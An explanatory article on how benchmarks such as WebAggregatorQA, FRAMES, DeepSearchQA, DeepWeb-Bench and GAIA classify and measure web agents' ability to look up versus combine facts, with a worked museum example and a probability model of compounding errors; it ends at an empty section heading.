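# Measuring how well web agents combine information: lookup, set operations, calculation and temporal reasoning

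## What does it mean for a web agent to combine information rather than look it up?

A web agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly calling tools such as web search, page reading, file reading and code execution. OpenAI's Deep Research is a commercial example. Some questions need only one fact, such as the year a museum opened. Others require the agent to combine several facts, for example by adding up visitor numbers, keeping only the items that meet two conditions, or calculating the number of years between two events.

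*Lookup* means finding a page that states the answer and reporting it. *Aggregation* means combining several retrieved facts to derive an answer that no page states; some papers call it compositional reasoning. Researchers study both with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with recorded answers. Readers cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the agent missed a fact or mishandled the facts it had, so they need to know which ability the questions require to interpret a score.

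### The agent's loop

Many web agents follow a scheme known as ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) formalizes this scheme. At step t, the model's input is the history hₜ = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where q is the question, each τ is a piece of written reasoning, each a is an action and each o is an observation, the text that a tool returned. The model then produces new reasoning and a new action. If the action is a tool call, the software executes it and appends the result to the history. If the action is an answer, the run ends. A run can also end without an answer if the model uses up its steps, the history outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, or a tool breaks. The full record of reasoning, tool calls and tool results on one question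 is the *trajectory*.

An agent looking up a museum's opening year may have a very short trajectory, with one search and one page. Hard questions require much longer trajectories. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of six models, the median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33.

Tools with the same name can return different things. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), a search returns a ranked list of snippets and addresses, and opening a page returns a summary written for the agent's query. Liu and colleagues' agents instead received the top five results, each cut to 512 tokens (word fragments), and the full text of any document they opened. This difference matters for aggregation because a summary may omit a figure needed for a sum, even though the trajectory shows a visit to the right page. *OffSeeker* (2026) adds code execution, which lets a model do arithmetic with a program. The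 agent in *WebAggregator* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can also click, scroll, type into forms, read files and request descriptions of images.

An agent's score depends on both the model and its *harness*, the software that supplies the model's tools, budget and instructions. For example, Wang and colleagues allowed 30 steps per question, while Liu and colleagues allowed 128 turns or 150 minutes.

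### Four museums and five questions

Take four invented museums. Each of the twelve values below stands on a different web page, and no page holds the table.

| Museum | Country | Opening year | Visitors in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Norway | 1912 | 340,000 |
| Birch | Portugal | 1968 | 910,000 |
| Cedar | Norway | 1987 | 620,000 |
| Elm | Chile | 1931 | 150,000 |

Five questions about the same data make quite different demands.

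| Question | Facts to find | Work left after finding them | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup: when did the Cedar open? | Cedar's opening year | None | 1987 |
| Two-step chain: how many visitors did the museum that opened in 1968 receive? | Which museum opened in 1968; that museum's visitors | None | 910,000 |
| Sum: how many visitors did the Alder and the Cedar receive together? | Two visitor figures | Add them | 960,000 |
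| Intersection: which of the four is in Norway and opened before 1950? | Four countries and at least two opening years | Keep what meets both conditions | Alder |
| Interval: how many years after the Alder did the Birch open? | Two opening years | Subtract the earlier from the later | 56 |

The sum, like a difference or a ratio, is an *element operation*, meaning that it acts on single retrieved values. The arithmetic is trivial, but the agent must still check that both visitor figures cover the same year and use the same counting method.

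The intersection is a *set operation*, an operation on a collection of items. Filtering, counting and ranking are also set operations. An agent that checks both conditions for every museum needs eight values. An agent that checks the countries first can rule out the Birch and the Elm, so it needs only six values, the four countries and two opening years. Either way, it has to consider every museum. If it leaves out the Alder because it can't find the country, it will report that no museum qualifies, and a reader can't tell from this answer that a museum is missing. A failed lookup is easier to notice, because the agent has no value to report.

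The interval falls under *temporal reasoning*, which covers intervals, order, change over time and what was true at a given date. Subtracting one year from another can give the wrong answer when a question asks for full years. If the Alder opened in December 1912 and the Birch in January 1968, the subtraction gives 56, but only 55 full years lie between them.

### Why a chain of lookups is not aggregation

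The two-step chain in the table is a small *multi-hop* question. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader must first work out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. Yorke is the *bridge entity*, the intermediate answer that links one search to the next. In the museum example, the bridge entity is the Birch.

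Such a question is hard because it doesn't include the bridge's name. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) shows the effect on systems that search only once and rank passages by their similarity to the question. A single search returned the full chain of evidence for only 7% of three-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset. An agent that searches repeatedly can do better by putting the name it has just found into its next query.

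But the last step of a chain may only require reading. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) defines the answer to a multi-hop question as a span of text inside one of the documents, and counts hops by the number of distinct documents the model draws on. A five-hop question therefore requires five documents, but the agent can copy the answer from one of them. Aggregation doesn't require a chain. The question about the Alder and the Cedar names both museums, so the agent can look up the two figures in either order and then combine them.

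Yang and colleagues' results separate the two demands. They first tested a model on ten paragraphs that included the two relevant ones, then made it search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Its F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on questions that compare two entities. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the fact that comparison questions usually name both entities, which makes them easier to retrieve. The model is long outdated, but this feature of the questions still applies.

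A question can require both looking up information and combining it. To find how many more visitors the museum that opened in 1968 received than the one that opened in 1931, an agent has to complete two chains of lookups and then subtract 150,000 from 910,000.

A practical test for aggregation is to give the agent every relevant page and see what work remains. Wang and colleagues applied this test when they built their benchmark, WebAggregatorQA, by requiring that each answer follow from reasoning over the pages and not appear directly in the retrieved text. The result depends on what people have published. Once someone posts the combined attendance of the Alder and the Cedar, finding that total only takes a lookup. Similarly, finding Europe's highest mountain is formally a ranking of all European mountains by height, but the system in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*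 (Talmor and Berant, 2018) sent such questions to a search engine without breaking them down, on the assumption that some document stated the answer.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) draws a related distinction between search benchmarks that test reasoning depth (multi-hop search) and those that test information width (collecting many parallel facts). The final operation can differ within either category. For example, an agent that has gathered a wide table may have to count its rows, average a column or simply print it. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "aggregation" in a narrower sense, for finding all the entities in a collection of texts that satisfy given conditions. This definition includes the museum intersection but not the two-museum sum.

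### Gold answers, gold references and scores

The *gold answer* is the answer a benchmark counts as correct, and the *gold references* are the pages the question writers recorded as support for it. Each test question in WebAggregatorQA has an answer, a written solution and a list of supporting URLs. BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, has 830 questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators marked an average of 6.1 documents per question as relevant evidence, and 2.9 of those as sufficient to derive the answer.

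An answer that is a single value is usually scored by *exact match*. The agent gets one point if its answer equals the gold answer after minor clean-up, such as removing articles, and zero otherwise. Many current benchmarks instead use a second language model to judge whether the two answers agree.

Scoring an answer that is a set requires finer measures than exact match. *Precision* is the share of returned items that are correct, *recall* is the share of correct items that the agent returned, and *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the question asks which of the four museums received more than 300,000 visitors, and the gold answer is Alder, Birch and Cedar. An agent that returns only Birch and Cedar has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80. An agent that returns all four museums has a precision of 3/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. Exact match gives both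 agents zero, while F1 ranks the agent that filtered nothing above the one that omitted a single museum.

*GISA* (2026), a benchmark for general information seeking, sorts its answers into items, sets, lists and tables. *WebSwarm* (2026), which tests agents on GISA and three other benchmarks, reports exact match for items and F1 for sets and lists. For two benchmarks whose answers are tables, it reports separate scores for correct cells, correct rows and fully correct tables.

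Older datasets also compute F1 over the words of a short answer, which works badly with numbers because "910,000 visitors" and "190,000 visitors" share half their words. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore sets F1 to zero whenever the numbers disagree.

Recall can also be measured for evidence, as the share of gold references that an agent retrieved, which can help explain a wrong answer. Suppose an agent gives 620,000 as the joint attendance of the Alder and the Cedar. It may never have found the Alder's figure. That would be a *retrieval failure*, a wrong answer caused by missing evidence. Or it may have found both figures but did not add them, which would be a *composition failure*. The answer is the same in both cases, so only the agent's trajectory can be used to tell them apart. Researchers disagree about which failure limits agents more.

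### History: from database operators to agents on the live web

The operations are much older than language models. Database languages such as SQL have long offered operators that select rows, join tables and intersect sets, and early web-agent software borrowed them. *An Expressive Language and Efficient Execution System for Software Agents* (Barish and Knoblock, 2005) describes Theseus, a system that executes plans written by a person. An operator named Wrapper fetches web pages and turns them into tables, and Select, Join, Union, Intersect, Minus and Aggregate then work on the tables. In the paper's house-hunting example, the plan collects listings page by page, removes houses stored by earlier runs, opens the detail page of each new house, keeps those that meet the buyer's criteria and emails the result. The person who wrote the plan chose the operations and their order, whereas a present-day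 web agent has to work these out from the question.

Question-answering datasets have used the same operators since 2018. Talmor and Berant split a complex question into simple ones, sent each to a search engine and combined the answers. One of their examples is which host city of the Euro 2012 football tournament is also the birthplace of the author of *Without End*. Searching for the book's author returns two candidates, Ken Follett, born in Cardiff, and Adam Zagajewski, born in Lviv. The system takes the union of the two birthplaces and intersects it with the list of host cities, which leaves Lviv. Their dataset, ComplexWebQuestions, has 34,689 questions, of which 45% are compositions (chains), 45% conjunctions, 5% superlatives and 5% comparatives. *LakeQA* (2026) restates the four types in database terms as join, intersection, argmax or argmin, and filter. Talmor and Berant's language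 also had a function for addition, but no question in ComplexWebQuestions required it.

HotpotQA, which came out in the same year, has about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues classified a sample of 100 by hand and found that 42% were chains through a bridge entity, 27% were comparisons and 15% asked for an entity with several properties at once. One question of this last type asks which former Pittsburgh Pirates player had the nickname "The Cobra". A search for the nickname leads to Dave Parker, and then only his team needs checking, so a question that has the form of an intersection may require almost no set operations. This helps to explain why Zhu and colleagues, using their find-all definition, put the share of aggregation questions in HotpotQA below 5%. Crowd workers also marked the sentences that supported each answer, an early form of gold references.

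DROP shifted the focus to calculation. Dua and colleagues collected 96,567 questions, each about a single paragraph, so systems didn't have to search for information. In a sample of 350 questions, 28.8% needed subtraction, 18.2% comparison, 16.5% counting, 11.7% addition and 11.7% sorting, and a question could need several operations. Dates already caused problems. For example, one question asks how many years after his marriage James Douglas succeeded to his father-in-law's title. The recorded answer is 10 (1553 minus 1543), but the passage places the marriage only before 1543.

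*Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) introduced a single operator language, modelled mainly on SQL, for ten such datasets. Its 13 operators include select, filter, aggregate, intersection and arithmetic, and annotators used them to split 83,978 questions into steps written in ordinary English. For example, "How many states border Colorado?" becomes three steps: return Colorado, return its border states, and return their number. *MoNaCo* (2025) extended the list to 31 operators for questions whose evidence is spread across dozens of documents.

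Early benchmarks for agents on the live web mostly set tasks such as booking a flight, where a sequence of clicks leads to a fixed end state. *INFOGENT* (Reddy, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) instead gathers facts from several sites. One component navigates, one extracts paragraphs, and a third, the aggregator, decides which paragraphs to keep and what to look for next. Aggregation here means collecting text, since the aggregator computes nothing and a separate language model writes the final answer from the stored paragraphs. WebAggregatorQA reintroduced the operators, this time on the live web, with questions that its builders sort into element operations, set operations, scientific analysis and temporal reasoning.

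## How do benchmarks classify the operations a question needs?

Wang and colleagues divide the four categories of WebAggregatorQA (element operations, set operations, temporal reasoning and science analysis) into 12 subtypes. They regard element and set operations as basic, and temporal reasoning and science analysis as advanced applications of them. Science analysis covers calculations so long or precise that the agent has to write code for them.

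### The 12 subtypes of WebAggregatorQA

The table gives a shortened version of their example question for each subtype. The last column lists what an agent still has to do once it has the facts, and is not part of their scheme.

| Category | Subtype | Example question | Work left after finding the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element | Retrieve | What hourly pay did the language-processing expert hired for a named research paper receive? | None |
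| Element | Inverse | Which American actor with a 1990s Academy Award took the most years after the win to release a first solo album? | Subtract years for each actor, take the largest |
| Element | Math | Which of several named actors had the Marvel debut film with the highest return on investment, and what was that return? | Calculate a ratio for each film, take the largest |
| Set | Filter | Of the countries with 15 or more gold medals at London 2012, take the one with the third-highest GDP per head. What was its Human Development Index? | Filter, rank, look up one more value |
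| Set | Existence | Which college had the most players in the 2023 NBA draft, and how many of them went in the first round? | Count by college, take the largest, count again |
| Set | Compose | How many of the 100 most populous cities in 2025 had shrunk since 2024? | Compare two values for each city, filter, count |
| Temporal | Change | Which country had the third-largest average yearly rise in nominal GDP between 1990 and 2022? | Calculate yearly rates, average them, rank |
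| Temporal | Interval calculation | Which of four named actors had the longest span between first and latest Oscar nominations without a win, and how long was it? | Subtract years, take the largest |
| Science analysis | Computation-intensive | What was Apple's average closing share price from January to October 2024? | Average a long list |
| Science analysis | Predict | What value does exponential smoothing forecast next for the data in an article by KFF, a health-policy organization? | Fit one parameter, calculate a forecast |
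| Science analysis | Statistic | What is the standard deviation of playoff win percentages among Cleveland Cavaliers head coaches with a playoff win? | Filter, calculate percentages, calculate their spread |
| Science analysis | Correlate | How strongly did Damian Lillard's points per game correlate with his team's win percentage over the 2012 to 2022 seasons? | Calculate a correlation coefficient |

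"Retrieve" is plain lookup, so on its own it combines nothing. An "inverse" question describes its subject through clues instead of naming it, so it resembles a multi-hop question with a hidden bridge entity. "Existence" checks whether an item belongs to a set, and "compose" combines two sets, for example by intersecting them.

The forecasting question shows why science analysis calls for code. Single exponential smoothing calculates each forecast as Fₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + (1 − α)Fₜ, where xₜ is the latest observation, Fₜ is the previous forecast and α is the weight of the latest observation. The agent has to run this formula over the historical data 99 times, with α going from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, and then make one more forecast with the α that gave the smallest mean squared error. The result can also depend on the first forecast, F₁, but the printed question doesn't give its value.

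A full question usually chains several subtypes. One published example starts from the countries with a land area above 2 million square kilometres whose population grew by less than 20% between 2010 and 2023. The agent must find which of them had the highest ratio of GDP growth to population growth, and then calculate the standard deviation of that country's yearly GDP per head. Wang and colleagues break the solution into nine steps:

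1. Retrieve: find each country's area and population.
2. Math: calculate population growth.
3. Filter: list the countries that meet the area condition and those that meet the population condition.
4. Compose: intersect the two lists.
5. Retrieve: find GDP and GDP growth for the countries that remain.
6. Math: divide GDP growth by population growth.
7. Filter: keep the country with the highest ratio.
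8. Math: divide its GDP by its population.
9. Statistic: calculate the standard deviation.

The recorded answer is China, with a standard deviation of 2,604 dollars. Step 3 of the published breakdown mistakenly keeps countries with population growth above 20%, the opposite of the question's condition.

### How an agent writes the questions

Wang and colleagues had an agent write the questions, and people revised only the test set. They first sampled 5,000 questions from existing datasets, including HotpotQA, and entered them into Google Search, which gave them more than 160,000 starting pages. The agent starts at one of these pages and explores by searching, following links, opening files and taking screenshots. In one example it starts with the actress Sarah Drew, moves to her television series, and ends at the ratings and reviews for individual seasons of *Grey's Anatomy*. The prompt sets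 a minimum number of websites to visit, and the first version of the paper, *Explore to Evolve* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives seven as an example.

The agent chooses the operations only after exploring. The second half of its prompt lists operations with sample questions, and the agent adapts them to the data it has found. For example, a standard deviation suits a table of yearly figures, and an intersection suits two lists of names. The question must draw on details from at least five to eight pages, and the prompt rules out arbitrary arithmetic, such as multiplying a year by a number of countries.

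The construction prompt requires only one operation from the list. The checking stage, which has two parts, raises the minimum to three different operations. While writing, the agent submits its draft to a tool that checks the number of operations, whether the wording is clear and self-contained, whether the question requires a search, and whether the answer will stay the same over time. The agent revises the draft until it passes. Afterwards, a second agent tries to solve the question, opens the reference pages and compares the recorded answer with them. It should reject, for example, an average that uses a temperature of 35°C where the page gives 37°C. These checks removed 11.72% of the questions.

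Language models count the operations in both checks, so how well the three-operation rule is enforced depends on how accurately they count. Wang and colleagues write that a model can't identify operations with full reliability unless it solves the question. They report only that many of the finished test questions contain multiple operations, so some may not have three.

Wang and colleagues also used this kind of labelling to influence which questions the agent wrote. They used GPT-4.1 to identify the operations in a preliminary batch, then changed the prompt to favour those that came up rarely. The mix of operations in the dataset is partly a result of this balancing, so it doesn't show how often people need each operation in practice.

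The process produced 9,883 questions with 54,064 different web addresses, and Wang and colleagues set 200 questions aside for testing. Three annotators revised these, spending an average of three hours on each question. Many questions had no unique answer. Wang and colleagues accepted this in the training data but not in the test set, so the annotators added constraints, such as naming the World Bank as the source of a figure. They also added reasoning steps to make the questions harder. In two rounds, an agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted the questions, and the annotators used its misunderstandings to find wording that was still ambiguous.

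At least two annotators then independently tried to answer each of the 200 questions, all of which had passed the automatic checks. They agreed with the recorded answer on 155. They gave up on four more as too difficult, but Wang and colleagues kept these after verifying the questions and references. The test set therefore contains 159 questions and excludes the other 41.

### How much of other benchmarks is lookup?

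Wang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks require too little combining of information. They estimate that 30.79% of the questions in WebWalkerQA, a benchmark in which agents navigate websites, require only simple entity localization, meaning the agent finds one item and reports it. Their estimate for TaskCraft, a set of automatically generated tasks, is 43.2%. Their example from WebWalkerQA asks when James Landay will speak in a 2024 awards series, which the agent can answer by copying the date and time from the event page.

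*Explore to Evolve* doesn't explain how it arrived at the percentages, and it gives the WebWalkerQA share as 30.79% in one place and 30.29% in another, so the figures are best read as rough estimates. Even at face value, they imply that more than half of the questions in each benchmark need something more. The paper's argument is stronger on what those questions need. According to *Explore to Evolve*, existing benchmarks mostly combine retrieval, inverse questions and filtering, and almost no question in WebWalkerQA needs large-scale computation.

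The share also depends on how one distinguishes a lookup from a filter. Wang and colleagues show a TaskCraft question that asks for UnitedHealth Group's return on equity in the fourth quarter of 2024 (23.7%). They label the solution as two operations, retrieving the company's results and filtering them for the return on equity. By that standard, nearly every lookup contains a filter, because an agent that reads one figure on a page has to ignore the others.

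### Three other schemes

Three more benchmarks classify these operations differently. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRAMES, whose questions each require 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks whose answers are often complete lists. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tables to fill in, each with eight companies or similar entities as rows and eight questions as columns.

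| Benchmark | Size | Categories | Main basis for sorting | Categories per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAggregatorQA | 159 test questions | Element, set, temporal, science analysis | Operation | Several |
| FRAMES | 824 questions | Numerical, tabular, multiple constraints, temporal, post-processing | Operation, with exceptions | One or more |
| DeepSearchQA | 900 questions | Structured retrieval, context management, logical reasoning | Mental demand | One or more |
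| DeepWeb-Bench | 100 tables with 64 cells each | Retrieval, derivation, reasoning, calibration | Stage of work | One for each column |

FRAMES classifies questions in the way closest to WebAggregatorQA. Its numerical reasoning type covers counting, comparison and calculation, as in a question about how many times faster the second-fastest bird in the Americas is than the fastest human. Its multiple constraints type covers questions whose conditions together identify one answer, such as the airport near the crossing of two named highways. Multiple constraints is the largest type, at about 36% of the dataset, followed by numerical reasoning at about 20%.

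Two of the remaining types describe something other than an operation. Tabular reasoning describes the format of the source. In its example, the agent must find how many runs the West Indies vice-captain scored at the 1983 World Cup, which takes one lookup to identify the player and another to find his runs in a table. Post-processing describes a stage, covering whatever the agent does after gathering the facts, such as converting a year into Roman numerals. In the temporal example, the agent must find who won the Oscar for costume design 16 years before Leonardo DiCaprio won for best actor. It has to subtract before it can make the final lookup, so combining facts is not always the last step.

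FRAMES also differs from WebAggregatorQA in that people wrote its questions and assigned the types. Krishna and colleagues had first tried a language model, but more than 30% of its output was invented questions or answers, and they found it hard to get questions that needed more than four articles. When annotators rechecked the answers three months later, they removed 5.5% of the questions because the answers had changed. The 30% and WebAggregatorQA's 11.72% are not comparable error rates. The 30% describes the raw output of a model that wrote from supplied text, while the 11.72% is the share that automatic checks caught after the writing agent had revised its drafts.

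The FRAMES types separated easy questions from hard ones for the models of 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% of the questions correctly from memory and 72.9% when given all the articles the annotators had listed. About 80% of the remaining errors were on numerical, tabular or post-processing questions. Krishna and colleagues treat 72.9% as the upper limit for a system with perfect retrieval, but that setup did not give the best result on numerical questions. A version of the model that searched Wikipedia in several rounds did better on those, although it reached only 66% overall.

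Gupta and colleagues sort the tasks in DeepSearchQA by what they demand of the agent. Structured retrieval requires several dependent search steps, such as finding the state where LaMotte established a fort and then the cities in that state with Amtrak stations. Context management tasks are difficult because of the amount of text, as when an agent must find every mention of a legal provision in 50 case files. Logical reasoning covers deduction, planning and resolving conflicts between sources. A hard example is to find which US state with a corporate income tax has the most Fortune 500 headquarters relative to its population.

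It is hard to tell from these demands which operations a question needs. The question about Amtrak stations and the search through the case files both end in a filter. Gupta and colleagues list the operations separately for some sample tasks. In one, a user is looking for a new home city, and the solution filters cities by house price, ranks them by green space, ranks the remaining ones by employment and excludes those with a clean air zone. The description of this task mentions both structured retrieval and maintaining context, so the three broad categories can overlap. The published results aren't split by category, so they don't show whether the categories differ in difficulty.

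DeepWeb-Bench groups questions into families by how far the answer lies from a published figure. *Retrieval* questions ask for a value stated in a primary document, such as a carmaker's yearly deliveries. *Derivation* requires a calculation from several published numbers, for example to find gross profit per vehicle. *Reasoning* adds a scenario or a projection, such as the effect of a future tax change on earnings per share. *Calibration* tests what the agent does when sources conflict or no reliable source has the answer. Every table has one retrieval, four derivation, two reasoning and one calibration column. This fixed division allows a separate score for each family, though derivation makes up half of the total score.

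The first two families correspond to lookup and aggregation. Derivation and reasoning are harder to tell apart because both can use the same arithmetic. One reasoning question asks how much of its operating profit the carmaker BYD stands to lose to a European Union tariff. The reference solution multiplies about 45,000 cars by an average price of 250,000 yuan and a tariff rate of 17%, then divides the result by a group profit of about 26 billion yuan to get roughly 7%. This goes beyond derivation only because it assumes that BYD bears the tariff. Xie and colleagues nevertheless classify an estimate of the computing power that chipmakers ship each year as derivation, and that estimate also depends on stated modelling assumptions.

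Benchmarks can classify the same question differently. The earlier museum question, which asks how many years after the Alder the Birch opened, is an interval calculation in WebAggregatorQA, but an annotator for FRAMES could label it both temporal and numerical. It would be derivation in DeepWeb-Bench, and it has no obvious category in DeepSearchQA because it requires neither a difficult search nor difficult thinking. "Reasoning" refers to all five types in FRAMES but only to scenarios and projections in DeepWeb-Bench, so scores for "reasoning" on the two benchmarks measure different things.

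### Where the categories of WebAggregatorQA overlap

WebAggregatorQA defines its four categories by three different criteria. Element operations differ from set operations in their input, which is a single value rather than a collection. Temporal reasoning is defined by subject matter, and science analysis by the tool the agent needs. A question can meet all three criteria at once. The question about GDP growth between 1990 and 2022 concerns change over time, ranks a set of countries and involves thousands of yearly figures, which makes code almost indispensable. Wang and colleagues file it under temporal reasoning, but science analysis would fit just as well.

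Several examples require operations beyond the subtype they illustrate. In the inverse example, the agent has to calculate an interval in years for every qualifying actor, and calculating intervals is the defining task of another subtype. "Inverse" describes how a question is worded, so an inverse question can involve any operation. Ranking has no subtype of its own, although six of the 12 examples require the agent to find the largest or third-largest item. Wang and colleagues label this step "sort" in one published solution and "filter" in another.

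The compose example overlaps with filtering. It asks how many of the 100 largest cities have shrunk, and the direct solution is to check each city and count those that have. One could also describe the solution as intersecting the 100 largest cities with all shrinking cities. Any filter can be rewritten this way, because applying two filters in turn gives the same result as intersecting two filtered lists. With the four museums, an agent can select the Norwegian ones (Alder and Cedar) and keep those that opened before 1950, or it can intersect the Norwegian museums with the early ones (Alder and Elm). Both methods give the Alder, so the label depends only on which method the person or model writing the solution chose.

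Averages don't belong to a single category either. The construction prompt lists "average" as a set operation and "mean" as a form of statistical analysis, and it uses Apple's average share price as an example of a computation-intensive task. The example for temporal change also includes an average of yearly growth rates. The sample labels in the second checking agent's prompt further complicate the classification by including processing a spreadsheet file, which is a way of handling a source.

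The construction prompt has no temporal heading. Its four headings are science analysis, element-wise operations, list- or set-wise operations, and element-set operations, and both versions of the paper print the same list. Time comes up only in examples. Trend forecasting appears under science analysis, and a comparison of warming in China with the global average between 2012 and 2021 appears under element-set operations. The prompts for the checks include the same list, so they don't define temporal reasoning either. However, Wang and colleagues adjusted the construction prompt to favour rare operations, and some versions may have contained more about time than the printed one.

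The temporal category appears later, when a language model labels the reference solutions by type of operation. It is unclear whether calculating a growth rate belongs in this category. In the nine-step solution above, population growth between 2010 and 2023 is labelled as element math, and no step is labelled as temporal. But the paper's own example of temporal change, the third-largest rise in GDP, also starts from growth rates.

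## What makes one question harder than another?

Labels such as "set operation" describe the work a question requires, not how hard that work is. Intersecting two short lists can be easier than finding one figure on an obscure website. Researchers can estimate difficulty by counting the facts, steps, tools or entities that a solution involves, or by recording how many agents or people fail the question.

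Counts can be made before any agent tries a question and don't change when better models appear, but they may miss what makes the question hard. Failure rates reflect difficulty from any source, but they depend on the models and harnesses tested and don't explain the failures. Using them can also be circular, because if a benchmark's hard questions are the ones models failed, low scores on those questions add no new information. A count is useful if it predicts which questions agents will fail.

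### GAIA's three levels

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at such a count. It sorts its 466 questions for general AI assistants into three levels, mainly by the number of steps and tools its annotators needed. The table also gives results for human annotators and for GPT-4 with plugins, which were add-ons for tasks such as browsing and calculation.

| Level | Typical solution | Questions | Human score | Human time | GPT-4 with plugins |
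|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tools, or one tool and at most 5 steps | 146 | 93.9% | 6.8 min | 30.3% |
| 2 | About 5 to 10 steps, several tools | 245 | 91.8% | 10.5 min | 9.7% |
| 3 | Any number of steps and tools | 75 | 87.3% | 17.7 min | 0% |

The sample question for level 1 asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne, which is a lookup. The level 2 sample shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, so the agent has to subtract. At level 3, the agent must identify an astronaut in a NASA photograph, find the other members of his group, and work out which of them spent the least time in space. The samples differ in both operation and length, so either difference could explain a lower score at a higher level.

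Mialon and colleagues apply the limits loosely. The acne question counts as level 1, even though its annotator recorded eight steps, including clicking "More" and scrolling. An agent whose first search returned the trial's page would need far fewer. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that "step" has no single definition and that a question can have many solutions, so the annotators' count is only a proxy.

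The levels still predicted the results. Across them, GPT-4's score fell from 30.3% to zero, while the human score fell by less than seven points. People mainly needed more time for the longer questions. Their time rose with the number of steps but was less clearly related to the number of different tools, so the number of steps seems to be the better measure of human effort.

Some short questions were hard for models. Mialon and colleagues note that GPT-4 and other assistants struggled with puzzles, many of which are at level 1. One puzzle is to work out the colours of a missing piece of a Rubik's cube. GPT-4 got it wrong, although it requires only careful deduction and no search.

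Scores on GAIA have risen a great deal since 2023. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent running on Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of the 165 public questions correctly. The harness also affected scores, with o4-mini scoring 58.2% in one harness on its low reasoning setting and 55.8% in another on its high setting. The levels' order of difficulty has been more stable than the scores. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 103 text-only GAIA questions, it scored 71.8% at level 1, 57.7% at level 2 and 33.3% at level 3.

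### Why more facts mean more failures

A simple probability model shows why questions that require more facts are harder. Suppose a question requires k facts and the agent gets each one right independently with probability p < 1. The probability that it gets all of them right is pᵏ, which falls as k grows.

| Probability per fact | 2 facts | 5 facts | 10 facts | 20 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
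| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A benchmark can make very hard questions by combining many easy facts. If a question requires 20 facts and errors are independent, an agent that is right about 95% of single facts would get all 20 right only about a third of the time. Longer questions also magnify differences between agents. Agents with 95% and 99% accuracy on single facts are four points apart on a one-fact question but 46 points apart on a 20-fact question.

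In the museum example, the sum needs two facts, and the intersection needs six if the agent checks the countries first. If the agent gets each fact right with probability 0.95, it gets all of them right with probability 0.90 for the sum and 0.74 for the intersection. For set operations, k also grows with the number of candidates the agent must check.

One wrong fact can make an answer wrong. In a trajectory that Wang and colleagues published, an agent reads the profiles of 20 university trustees to find the year between 2014 and 2024 in which the most trustees joined. It records 2014 for Mori Hosseini, who became chair that year but had been a member since 1999. The correct answer is a tie between 2014 and 2018, but the agent answered 2014, and a single extra entry for that year would be enough to break the tie.

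### When facts are not independent

The model assumes that the agent succeeds or fails on each fact independently, which is often untrue. If ten yearly GDP figures are in one World Bank table, an agent that finds the table will probably get all ten, and one that misses it may get none. The chance of getting all ten is then closer to p, the chance of getting any one figure, than to p¹⁰.

Averaging accuracy over different questions can also make the predicted success rate too low. Suppose an agent gets every fact right on half of the questions but only 90% of facts right on the other half. Its average accuracy per fact is 95%, which predicts a success rate of 60% on ten-fact questions. The actual rate is the average of 100% and 35%, about 67%.

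Some errors also don't affect the answer. The Elm is in Chile, so an agent looking for Norwegian museums that opened before 1950 can have the wrong opening year for the Elm and still answer correctly.

Errors can also lead to further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates from a manual review that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA resemble it. The estimate is rough because judging whether a single step in such a task was correct is often subjective. Because of self-conditioning, pᵏ can be too low if p is an average over all steps of all runs. Under exact match, the first wrong fact that changes the answer already loses the point, so later errors don't affect the score. They do lower p, however, which then understates how accurate the agent is before its first error.

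Actual success can fall below pᵏ too. If an agent becomes less accurate as its history grows, p is lower for the twentieth fact than for the first, and a rate measured on short questions will overestimate success on long ones. The formula also leaves out errors in combining the facts, which can occur even if every fact is right.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap directly, although on software tasks rather than web questions. Its agents work through chains of up to 20 subtasks by sending requests to simulated online services. The 19 models passed 93% of individual subtasks and 61% of 20-subtask chains, or 74% excluding the groups of chains that no model passed. Pass rates on these chains were 33 percentage points higher than the product of the pass rates for the separate subtasks.

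Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final answer, the final state of the system, and earlier results that later work depends on. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask, so the effective k was probably below 20. In 77% of failed runs, the agent had brought the system to the correct final state and failed only when it delivered the answer, so a model with the same risk at every step doesn't fit the failures well.

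### Counting entities and properties

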